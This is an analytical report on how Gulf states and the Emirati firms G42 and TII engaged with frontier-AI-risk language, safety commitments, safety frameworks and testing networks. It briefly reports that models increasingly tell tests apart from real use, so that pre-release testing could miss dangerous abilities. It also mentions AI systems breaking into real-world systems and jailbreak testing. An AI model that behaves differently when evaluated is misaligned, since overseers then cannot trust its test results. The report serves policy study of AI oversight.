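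If Saudi officials accepted the language in May 2024 but had turned against it by February 2025, the Paris text should have suited them better. Only the sentence commending the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety might have bothered them. A government that had come to dislike the whole safety agenda could have refused the text over that sentence. But Saudi Arabia had taken part in both summits, and Al-Ghamdi used his Paris speech to promote the kingdom's own work on AI governance, including its publication of 65 policies on an OECD site.

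### Why the Seoul signature is weak evidence of support

Accepting frontier-risk language does not necessarily show support for it either. Saudi Arabia and the UAE accepted the Seoul ministers' wording, but so did the other 25 countries listed with them. The text was not binding, and refusing it would have set them apart from the other countries.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of governments keen on frontier-risk language would have signed in Seoul, along with 85% of indifferent ones and 40% of those opposed. An analyst who initially considers the three attitudes equally likely, then learns that a government signed, should revise the probabilities to about 43% keen, 39% indifferent and 18% opposed. The signature roughly halves the probability of opposition but barely helps the analyst distinguish enthusiasm from indifference, which is necessary to show that a Gulf state supported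 the language.

Opponents may also sign to avoid the consequences of refusing. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration while rejecting global governance of AI. If 70% of opponents would have signed in Seoul, a signature there lowers the chance that a delegation opposed the frontier-risk language only to 28%.

It helps to divide the possible positions more finely than "for" and "against":

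- **Proposing** means asking for frontier-risk language to go into a text. The evidence would be a draft, a negotiator's account or a public call for such wording.
- **Defending** means arguing for the language when others would drop it, or objecting in public once it has gone.
- **Accepting** means signing a text that contains it, with no sign of having shaped the wording.
- **Ignoring** means taking part without mentioning it.

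A delegation that proposed or defended frontier-risk language counts as having backed it. A delegation counts as having resisted it only if there is evidence of one of the four kinds listed at the start of this section. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration comes close to defending such language, although the "national security" concerns it cited are broader than frontier risk and the government may have had other motives.

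The UAE accepted frontier-risk language at Bletchley and in Seoul, and it still signed in Paris when that language was dropped. The comparison with nuclear diplomacy that Omar Al Olama made in New Delhi is the closest an Emirati official has come to backing such language, but he named no danger from AI and did not ask for any wording. Since Seoul, the UAE appears to have ignored frontier-risk language.

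Saudi Arabia also accepted the language twice. Its best opportunity to defend that language was in Paris, because the Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on capability thresholds ready by then, and Al-Ghamdi could have asked what had happened to them. Arab News reported him as saying that governance could "mitigate risks", but the risks he described were bias and inequality. With the eleven from the other summits, this makes twelve Gulf remarks, and it belongs with the general ones about safety and governance.

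Oman has endorsed only the New Delhi Declaration, so it has neither accepted nor refused frontier-risk language. Its minister did not mention the subject in a speech there. Qatar sent a minister to Seoul but may not have had the chance to join the ministers' statement, so there is too little evidence to judge its position. The positions of Kuwait and Bahrain can't be judged either.

### The next tests: Geneva and the Manchester Compact

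The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists its two priorities as using AI for prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The result could resemble the New Delhi summit or be closer to Seoul. The Swiss have left room for "developments in a rapidly evolving field" and plan preparatory events and consultations open to governments. The physicist Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, will help shape the summit as the government's delegate, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

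Geneva is mainly a test of the UAE, which is a partner in the summit and will host the next one. Its officials should have more opportunity to suggest wording than at earlier summits, where they were one delegation among many. A written Emirati contribution to the consultations that mentioned loss of control would be the first clear evidence that the UAE backs frontier-risk language. If a draft mentioned loss of control and the final text didn't, we would need to know who asked for the change.

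Saudi Arabia faces a different test from the UAE because only Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be kept out of the hands of "bad actors".

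On the six questions used for the summit texts, the British proposal scores about 3½, the same as the Bletchley Declaration. The proposal covers frontier AI, loss of control and outside evaluation, and mentions misuse without naming weapons or cyberattacks. It has no capability thresholds and gives governments no task with a deadline.

It is still only a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The leaders' summit under the British presidency is in November 2027, but Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

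The G20's current position differs greatly from the British one. In September 2026 its ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), in which they favour existing rules for each sector and ask governments to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". Neither the principles nor the accompanying ministerial statement contains frontier-risk language. Saudi Arabia took part, represented by the head of its communications regulator, according to the Saudi Communication, Space and Technology Commission's *Saudi Arabia Participates in the G20 Innovation Working Group Ministerial Meeting*.

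This does not show Saudi resistance. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that all 20 countries had agreed to the statement. They include Britain, whose prime minister warned of a "dangerous tipping point" less than three months later.

A Saudi signature on a strong Manchester Compact would be somewhat better evidence than the one in Seoul. The G20 works by consensus, so a member that dislikes a sentence can hold up the whole text, whereas at the AI summits it can simply decline to sign. But the United States may object first, and a Saudi delegation that shared its view could then keep quiet. If the Compact comes out weak, it would take a footnote like the one from Bengaluru or an account from the negotiators to show whether Saudi Arabia helped weaken it.

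## Whether the Emirati companies kept their Seoul commitments

In May 2024, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) both promised to publish a policy on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. G42 published its policy five days before the summit. TII missed the deadline, and there is no sign that it has published one since.

### What the companies promised

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, China's Zhipu AI and the two from Abu Dhabi. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists all 20 in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None is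 Saudi, so there is no Saudi company record to compare with the Emirati one.

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The signatories promised to:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close each model comes to them;
- explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds;
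- not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can do that;
- publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit;
- be open about how they carry all this out, unless openness would increase the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. They also apply only to frontier models, so a company whose models are well behind the frontier could argue that it has nothing to set thresholds for. Failing to publish a framework would be harder to justify, because every signatory promised to publish one by a fixed date.

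| Promise | G42 | TII |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework before the Paris summit | Published 5 February 2025 | None found |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Biological and cyber misuse | None found |
| Conditions for halting work on a model | Yes | None found |
| Public account of how it is working | October 2025, without results against the thresholds | No framework to report on |

### G42's framework

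Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*, reported the launch on 6 February, the day French and Emirati officials signed the data-centre agreement in Paris. G42 had written the framework with help from METR and from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

G42 set two capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve published frameworks, quotes them. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do much more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage".

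G42's biological threshold is fairly easy to turn into a test. Researchers can give beginners a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, let half of them use the model, and see whether that half does better. The company's cyber threshold is looser, because "critical damage" could mean a day without email or a week without electricity. Amazon's framework defines its cyber threshold more exactly, as a model that lets someone with roughly undergraduate knowledge of hacking find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. The Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and G42's cyber wording makes that difficult.

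G42's framework has no threshold for loss of control. In its online summary, G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential future additions. According to METR, eight of the other eleven companies cover loss of control or the automation of AI research in some form, while Meta and Cohere cover neither. G42's framework also omits chemical weapons. The Seoul ministers, including the UAE's, had named both chemical weapons and models that evade human oversight, so the framework is narrower on both than the text G42's own government endorsed. It does cover cyberattacks, which the ministers left out.

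In October 2025, G42 wrote that its framework's thresholds also cover "autonomous decision-making risks". This is probably loose wording rather than a new threshold, because METR's comparison, updated that December, still lists only biological and cyber thresholds.

Each threshold is tied to two tiered sets of safeguards. One limits what users can do with a model, and the other protects the model from theft.

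| Level | Safeguards on use | Safeguards against theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic measures | No special measures; open release is possible |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of prompts | Controlled access, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing, phased release | Encryption, several people needed for access |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

If G42 tested a new model and found it starting to give beginners useful help with growing a pathogen, the company would have to move the model up both ladders before releasing it. If it couldn't put the safeguards in place, it would have to stop. Setting conditions for halting is the most demanding of the Seoul promises. METR found such conditions for both deployment and development in G42's framework, and only six of the twelve frameworks include both.

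G42's framework is vaguest about security level 4, the level that the most dangerous models would need. In the passages that METR reproduces, levels 3 and 4 both require protection against determined, state-backed attempts to steal the model, and it is hard to tell what level 4 adds. G42's summary lists measures for level 3 but gives little more than the word "maximum" for level 4. G42 isn't unusual in this. Google DeepMind left its own highest recommended security level to the AI field as a whole, and Microsoft wrote that the security practices for its most dangerous category still need work.

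A governance board oversees G42's framework. In its press release, the company named four members: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. Judging by their titles, all four are G42 employees. For outside scrutiny, G42 planned annual external reviews and a published transparency report.

### Did the promised reports and reviews appear?

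G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* came out on 7 October 2025, eight months after the company's safety framework. It describes G42's committees, risk assessments, staff training and purchasing rules. The part most relevant to the Seoul commitments is the procedure for stopping a project. A committee for frontier models and sensitive uses reviews risky projects before development begins. If the committee finds the risk too high and the team can't reduce it, the project does not go ahead.

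G42 had promised in the press release that the report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments", but the report contains few of either on severe risk. G42 does not name a model that it tested against the biological or cyber threshold, give a result, or assign any model to one of the four levels. Most of the figures concern ordinary responsible-AI work, such as the 92% of full-time staff who had completed AI literacy training. G42 and its health company M42 developed two public leaderboards that compare models on clinical safety and the quality of their Arabic. These are useful but do not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

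The commitments allow companies to keep dangerous or commercially sensitive details private. G42 could still have published a statement that none of its models had reached a threshold, which would not have helped an attacker or a competitor. It may have had no model close enough to a threshold to be worth testing, but saying so would also have been informative.

There is less evidence that G42 underwent the outside reviews it had promised. Eight months after launching the framework, it was still writing that it "will conduct annual external governance audits". In February 2026, a year after the launch, its *Publications* page listed the framework, the transparency report and two papers on employment, but no external review. An auditor may have reported privately, and G42 did not clearly promise to publish the reviews. Their absence from the website therefore doesn't prove that it broke its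 word, but it leaves outsiders with only G42's own account of its conduct.

Some of G42's governance arrangements were also still new in October 2025. The framework's timetable allowed six months for setting up governance and another six for expanding safeguards and adversarial testing. After eight months, the executive council that heads G42's responsible-AI structure had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had barely begun work. G42 was still putting incident-reporting procedures in place. The company intends to update the transparency report every year, so a second edition was due around October 2026. That edition is the best place to look for a completed audit or a first test result.

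### Third place, with 24%

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, is the most detailed outside assessment. It scored the twelve published frameworks and placed G42 third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological attack or an amount of economic damage from a cyberattack. A company scores 0% if it says nothing about a criterion, 10% if it only mentions it, and 25% if it gives a partial answer with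 few details. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than wording that leaves the company a choice ("we may consider"). One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

The criteria fall into four groups that count equally towards the total.

| | G42 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 17% | 26% | 32% | 16% |
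| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 21% | 28% | 17% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 24% | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Governance | 38% | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| **Overall** | **24%** | **34%** | **33%** | **18%** |

G42 ranks third because of its governance score, which was higher than every other company's except Anthropic's. Its scores in the other three groups are within three points of the median. Without governance, its average would fall to about 20% and it would rank fifth, with Meta and Google DeepMind also ahead of it. So its framework is unusually good at setting out who oversees risk, but about average at identifying the risks and saying what the company will do about them.

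Even the governance score needs some care, because the study covers what a company wrote in its framework, not what it did. A promise of an annual external audit can earn credit before any audit takes place. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document that its framework had led people to expect. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company that clearly defined a threshold but set it far too high could still score well.

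A mark of 24% is less bad than it sounds because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54%. The ranking is more informative than the percentage, but it also depends on the method. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

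SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, because it had helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose in their footnotes. An adviser naturally steers a client towards the practices it thinks important, and SaferAI's criteria are a list of those practices. G42 may therefore have done well partly because of SaferAI's help, even if the scoring wasn't lenient. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for every score, so sceptics can check their work, and a score as low as 24% does not suggest favouritism. Still, G42 leads Meta by only three points, and the safest reading is that its framework is somewhere in the upper half of a weak field.

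The other main outside source on G42's framework is a comparison by METR, which also helped G42 write the framework. METR's involvement matters less because it didn't rank the companies and mostly quoted their own words. Still, both sources come from organisations connected to the framework.

### TII: open models and no framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a full framework by December 2025, and another two, IBM and Samsung, had each published something narrower. METR lists TII among the six that had published nothing suitable, along with 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Stelling and colleagues name the same six in a version of their study revised after February 2026, a year past the deadline.

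Other respected companies also missed the Paris summit deadline, including France's best-known AI developer. This makes TII's failure less remarkable but doesn't excuse it. A small developer could have written a short framework. METR has drafted a sample for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, and G42, which is based in the same city as TII, wrote a framework of its own.

The lack of a framework matters more at TII than at many companies because TII releases its models openly. In the press release announcing the commitments, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models". In the same release, the British government reported that the signatories would withhold a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough.

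Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for misuse, block an account or switch the model off, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. METR makes the general point that safeguards on use work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure.

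A developer can keep both promises by testing each model before release, publishing the safe ones and keeping back any that cross a threshold. G42's framework takes roughly this approach, allowing open release at the lowest security level and requiring controlled access from the second level up. Meta, which also releases open models, has published thresholds too. The tests have to be stricter for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer must assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, and cannot recall the model if the tests miss something.

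TII may well run such tests, but without a framework, outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, would make it withhold a model. Since 2024, its position has amounted to a public policy of openness and a promise of restraint with no details.

The institute's best defence is that its Falcon models are not frontier models, so the commitments don't yet apply to them. This defence has some force, but the commitments define "frontier" relative to the most advanced models, so they exclude increasingly capable models as the field advances. According to METR, OpenAI judged in 2025 that one of its systems, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. An open model that reached the same level in 2027 would probably be well behind the frontier, and so outside the commitments. It would be as useful to an attacker as the 2025 system, but without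 the safeguards.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned of uncontrolled harms from open-weight models and devoted a section to stronger safeguards for "irreversible release".

### Does a company's pledge show its government's view?

G42 and TII are close enough to the Abu Dhabi authorities that they are unlikely to have signed against the government's wishes. The UAE also endorsed the ministers' statement a day after G42 and TII signed. The Emirati leadership was therefore probably comfortable with promises about severe risk, at least in May 2024.

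The difference between G42's and TII's behaviour fits company motives better than state policy. If the leadership had wanted Emirati developers to adopt thresholds, TII should have been easier to direct because it is part of a government research body. But TII published nothing, while G42, which has private and foreign shareholders, met the deadline. G42 depends on American chips and partners, and a respectable safety policy helps to reassure those partners. Microsoft, one of its shareholders, signed the same commitments and has its own framework. TII gives its models away and has fewer partners to reassure.

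Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to define their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to share with those parties details too sensitive to publish. A government that cared about severe risk could therefore have helped shape the thresholds. In its transparency report, G42 credits SaferAI and METR with helping on the framework but mentions no Emirati official. The report refers to the country's AI ministry as the body responsible for oversight, and to general national ethics principles such as fairness, transparency and safety, which don't tell a developer when to stop work on a model. The government may have commented on the framework privately, but there is no evidence that it did.

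A law requiring developers to publish a framework would be much stronger evidence of the UAE government's view than G42's framework, which shows the company's own position. California, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. If the UAE had a similar law, the government as well as TII would have to deal with the institute's lack of a framework.

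### Later pledges

G42 has made further promises since 2025, mostly on other subjects. In an undated announcement, it said it intended to develop an "assurance framework" for the advanced American chips in its data centres, building on the UAE's part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the AI supply chain. The framework is meant to show that only authorised users have access to the chips. This addresses the American government's worry about where its technology ends up, but not the risks from what a model can do, since an authorised user can still train a dangerous one.

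In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had started. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said, "Frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). That brings G42 closer to TII's position and makes its own framework harder to apply. Under the framework, only models at the lowest security level, with minimal hazardous abilities, are candidates for open release, and fewer frontier models are likely to qualify as they become more capable. If G42 openly releases a frontier model, it should be able to say which level it assigned and why, which would be the first public test of the thresholds it set in 2025.

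It remains unconfirmed whether G42, TII or a Saudi company such as Humain joined any company commitments at the New Delhi summit. This could be checked against the Indian hosts' list of signatories. G42's agreement with Credo AI at the summit was a business deal, so it doesn't count as such a commitment.

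## Whether Gulf states joined the scientific and testing work that followed

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the British hosts published two statements that began separate lines of work. One set up a scientific report on frontier AI, which every country at the summit supported. The other set out a plan for governments to test new frontier models, which the leading AI companies agreed to with only ten countries and the EU. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have taken part in the report since the beginning, but as of July 2026 neither had joined the group of governments working on testing.

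### The scientific report

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists both Gulf states among the countries that agreed to support a report that Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair. The report was to summarise existing research on what frontier models can do and what could go wrong, without recommending policies. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

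The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, with separate chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, among others. Saudi Arabia and the UAE stayed involved as the report concentrated on frontier risk, even though the summit declarations were dropping it.

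Saudi Arabia and the UAE take part through the Expert Advisory Panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's membership list, updated on 4 July 2025, names Fahad Albalawi, a senior AI adviser at SDAIA, as the Saudi nominee. The Emirati nominee is Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager in the federal office for AI, the digital economy and remote work, which is Omar Al Olama's portfolio. Either government may have changed its nominee before the 2026 edition was published.

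According to the same page, the panel represents the 30 nations that Britain invited to Bletchley, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are not among the 30, so they were almost certainly missing from Bletchley because Britain hadn't invited them.

The panel's influence is limited. Outside specialists first review early drafts of individual parts. The writers then send a combined draft to the panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations, and use the comments "where appropriate". According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers had full discretion over the content, while the panel gave "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any particular policy.

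A nomination is therefore weak evidence that a government agrees with the findings, though it does show some willingness to stay associated with them. Not every government kept this up. The United States had a nominee on the July 2025 list but is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition.

The report's procedures allow dissenting views to appear in the text if the experts can't agree, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel* (2024). A researcher could search each edition for objections from Gulf panellists, which could be useful evidence of resistance.

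G42 reviewed the 2026 edition too, as one of 18 companies. Another reviewer is listed as "HumAIn", which could be the Saudi company Humain, but the spelling differs and the list gives no country. The UN has a separate scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members include Tuka Alhanai of the UAE but nobody from Saudi Arabia, according to the UN's *Panel Members*.

### Did Saudi Arabia help to draft it?

The Saudi state news agency announced that SDAIA had taken part for the second year running in the "preparation" of the report. Asharq Al-Awsat carried the agency's account under a stronger headline, *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Al Riyadh Daily used the same headline but also wrote of "preparing" in the text.

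"Preparation" is a fair, if generous, word for the role of an organisation whose adviser commented on a draft. "Drafting" is wrong, because the 2026 edition lists its writers separately and none of them comes from a Saudi institution. The mistake may have come from translation. Albalawi's own description, in his OECD profile, *Fahad Ali Albalawi*, is more accurate. It lists him as a 2024 "expert panelist" for the report and a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability.

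The agency's summary of the findings matters more than the headline, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. It has four main messages:

- regulation and science must keep up with AI's growing capabilities;
- safety research needs investment, so that systems remain under "effective human oversight";
- countries should coordinate on common standards;
- the benefits of AI should be shared fairly.

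The second message comes closest to addressing frontier risk. It also mentions "technical compliance research", which may be "alignment research" translated into Arabic and back. If so, the Saudi agency passed on one of the report's central concerns, but in words few readers would recognise.

The Saudi summary says that AI needs human oversight but doesn't say what might happen if that oversight failed. It has large omissions, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility of losing control of a model. Bengio and colleagues wrote that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices developing biological weapons. They also reported that models were more often telling tests apart from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability.

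Saudi press coverage of Seoul followed the same pattern, keeping the general commitment to safety but leaving out the weapons. The omission is a little more significant this time because the announcement came from the government's own agency and SDAIA had seen the draft, but it doesn't show that SDAIA disputed the findings.

### The smaller group that agreed to test models

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the governments behind the second statement. They are the same ten countries, plus the EU, that later issued the Seoul Statement of Intent, and none is a Gulf state. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

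These governments accepted a growing role in making sure outside evaluators examine frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing staff, work towards shared methods, and pass results to other countries where companies would deploy the model. A government in the group could therefore hope to learn, for example, that a new model was unusually good at finding flaws in banking software before its own banks used it. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution.

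The statement does not say who chose the participants. As host and chair, Britain almost certainly did.

In Seoul, the leaders of the same group went further, saying in the Statement of Intent that they aimed to develop an international network "among key partners" to advance the science of AI safety. The network started in November 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

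Its membership differs slightly from the Seoul group's. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published in July, lists ten members, still none of them from the Gulf: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy are not separate members, and Kenya joined without having been part of either leaders' statement.

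The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025 that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This name change also dropped the word "safety", though the members still work on how to test advanced models. A search for Gulf membership needs to cover both names.

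### Testing bodies in the Gulf

The UAE had no AI safety institute in July 2025, when the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai published *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*, a policy brief calling for one. The brief describes a "critical gap" between the country's success in building AI and its role in AI security. It argues largely on investment grounds that an institute would protect the money going into Emirati data centres and help the UAE meet American conditions on keeping advanced chips from being diverted elsewhere. But the proposal also includes research on advanced AI security and international coordination, so at least some people close to government were interested in such work.

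Ten months later the UAE did open a testing body, the National AI Test and Validation Lab. Open Innovation AI (2026), an Emirati company that built it with the American firm Cisco, says in a press release that the lab is already operating under the government's Cyber Security Council. The lab tests models, agents and applications, and gives a national certification mark to those that pass.

The published list of tests includes resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), leaks of private data, tampering with a model's weights, and risks from agents that use software tools. These tests are useful to, for example, a hospital that wants an AI agent to book appointments, because the lab could find out whether a patient can trick the agent into revealing someone else's records. The list does not include tests of whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen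 or would try to escape its operators' control. The work on agents might develop in that direction, and some tests may be unpublished, but so far the lab looks like a certification service for AI products rather than a counterpart to the British institute.

It could still matter for TII, which has published no safety framework. Emirati developers can submit models before market release, so TII could have the lab examine a new Falcon model before releasing it. The press release mentions no duty to do so.

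The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) has an AI risk management framework that gives organisations principles, shared terms and a process for handling risk, but no model-testing rules, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's guide *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy, open for comment until 3 May 2026, may go further. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* records that the draft contains a testing requirement and lists discrimination, bias and safety as the concerns behind it. It would be worth checking whether "safety" in the final policy includes severe risks, and whether anyone other than the developer has to run the tests. There is no sign so far of a Saudi government body that tests frontier models.

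### Did anyone deliver what the Seoul ministers promised?

The ministers' statement in Seoul included its own tasks, and it is only fair to judge Saudi Arabia and the UAE on these alongside the other 25 countries that signed.

| Task | Result | Who did the work | Gulf part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support further scientific reports | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Independent writers, with government nominees as reviewers | Saudi and Emirati nominees on the panel |
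| Establish safety testing guidelines | First guidance completed in July 2026 | The international network | None found |
| Develop threshold proposals before Paris | Research and discussion, but no agreed proposals found | Mainly the OECD and the British institute | None found |

On testing, the ministers had planned to work through "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", so not having an institute didn't excuse a country from the work. The network has done part of that work. It first published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, according to a notice from NIST, the US standards agency, titled *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities, since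 a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

That was more than two years after Seoul, and most of the governments whose ministers signed there were not involved. Of the 27 signatory countries, nine belong to the network and another four (Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) are represented through the EU. The other fourteen include Saudi Arabia and the UAE, along with Switzerland, Israel, India and New Zealand, so the Gulf states' absence from this work is common among Seoul signatories.

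Arabic safety tests were an obvious contribution for the two Gulf states to make. The ministers had asked for testing methods that take account of different languages, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Arabic. SDAIA or an Emirati university could have built and shared such tests without belonging to any network.

Nobody appears to have delivered the thresholds. The closest thing was an OECD project that surveyed 166 experts and held a public consultation between August and October 2024. The OECD's *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked whether the computing power used to train a model was a suitable trigger for extra precautions, what other triggers might work, and what should happen to systems that exceeded them. The researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group that November, according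 to the OECD's (2025) meeting summary.

In Paris, the OECD and the British institute ran a session on thresholds at a conference attached to the summit. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* cites the ambition that the 27 countries and the EU had agreed, so the organisers knew about the deadline. However, the session was a discussion among experts, and the Paris statement did not take it up. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, criticises the French programme for also leaving out any follow-up on the companies' safety frameworks. Six months later, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

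Britain did more than most signatories but still has no agreed proposal. The whole group failed to set thresholds, so their absence is not evidence about Saudi Arabia or the UAE in particular.

### Left out, or not interested?

Exclusion is a good explanation for the Gulf states' absence from the testing group in 2023 and 2024. The governments agreed to the group in a session for invited leaders and wrote of working with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", so Saudi Arabia or the UAE could not have joined just by signing.

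The explanation is weaker after that. The governments at Bletchley had said they would look to include more countries, and Kenya was in the network from its first month. Kenya may be a special case, because the same passage of the Bletchley statement promised help for developing countries, and the rich Gulf states would not have qualified for it. There is no public record that Saudi Arabia or the UAE asked to join, or that the members turned them down.

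Distrust may have played a part. Members of such a network can learn where a model is dangerous and how to get past its safeguards, and American officials have long worried about US technology leaking through the Gulf. That obstacle seems to be shrinking for the UAE and Qatar. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that both had signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of such technology. Six of the other eight signatories, including the United States and Britain, are members of the testing network. Saudi Arabia did not sign the declaration.

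The network connects institutes, and neither Gulf state had one, which was also a practical obstacle to joining. But the UAE could afford a national laboratory to certify AI products, so it could presumably have afforded a small team to test for biological risks. Its choice to build only the laboratory suggests that frontier testing was a low priority, at least until recently.

The best evidence of Emirati interest is from September 2026 and is unrelated to the summits. Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati foreign minister, signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as did his Bahraini counterpart, Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani. The document asks for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international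 institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The call scores about 4½ on the six questions used for the summit texts, more than the Bletchley Declaration. It names frontier AI, loss of control, thresholds and outside evaluation. It gets only half a point for misuse because it describes AI systems that broke into real-world systems but doesn't mention people misusing them. It gets no point for a deadline because it doesn't set one.

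These signatures are stronger evidence of concern than the ones in Seoul. Leaders or ministers from only 20 countries signed on the first day, along with the president of the European Commission, and the United States, Britain, France and China were not among them. A government that didn't care could have stayed off the list without anyone noticing. The call is good evidence that the UAE no longer ignores frontier risk, as it appeared to have done since Seoul from the summit record alone. It is also the first evidence of any position from Bahrain, which has endorsed none of the summit texts.

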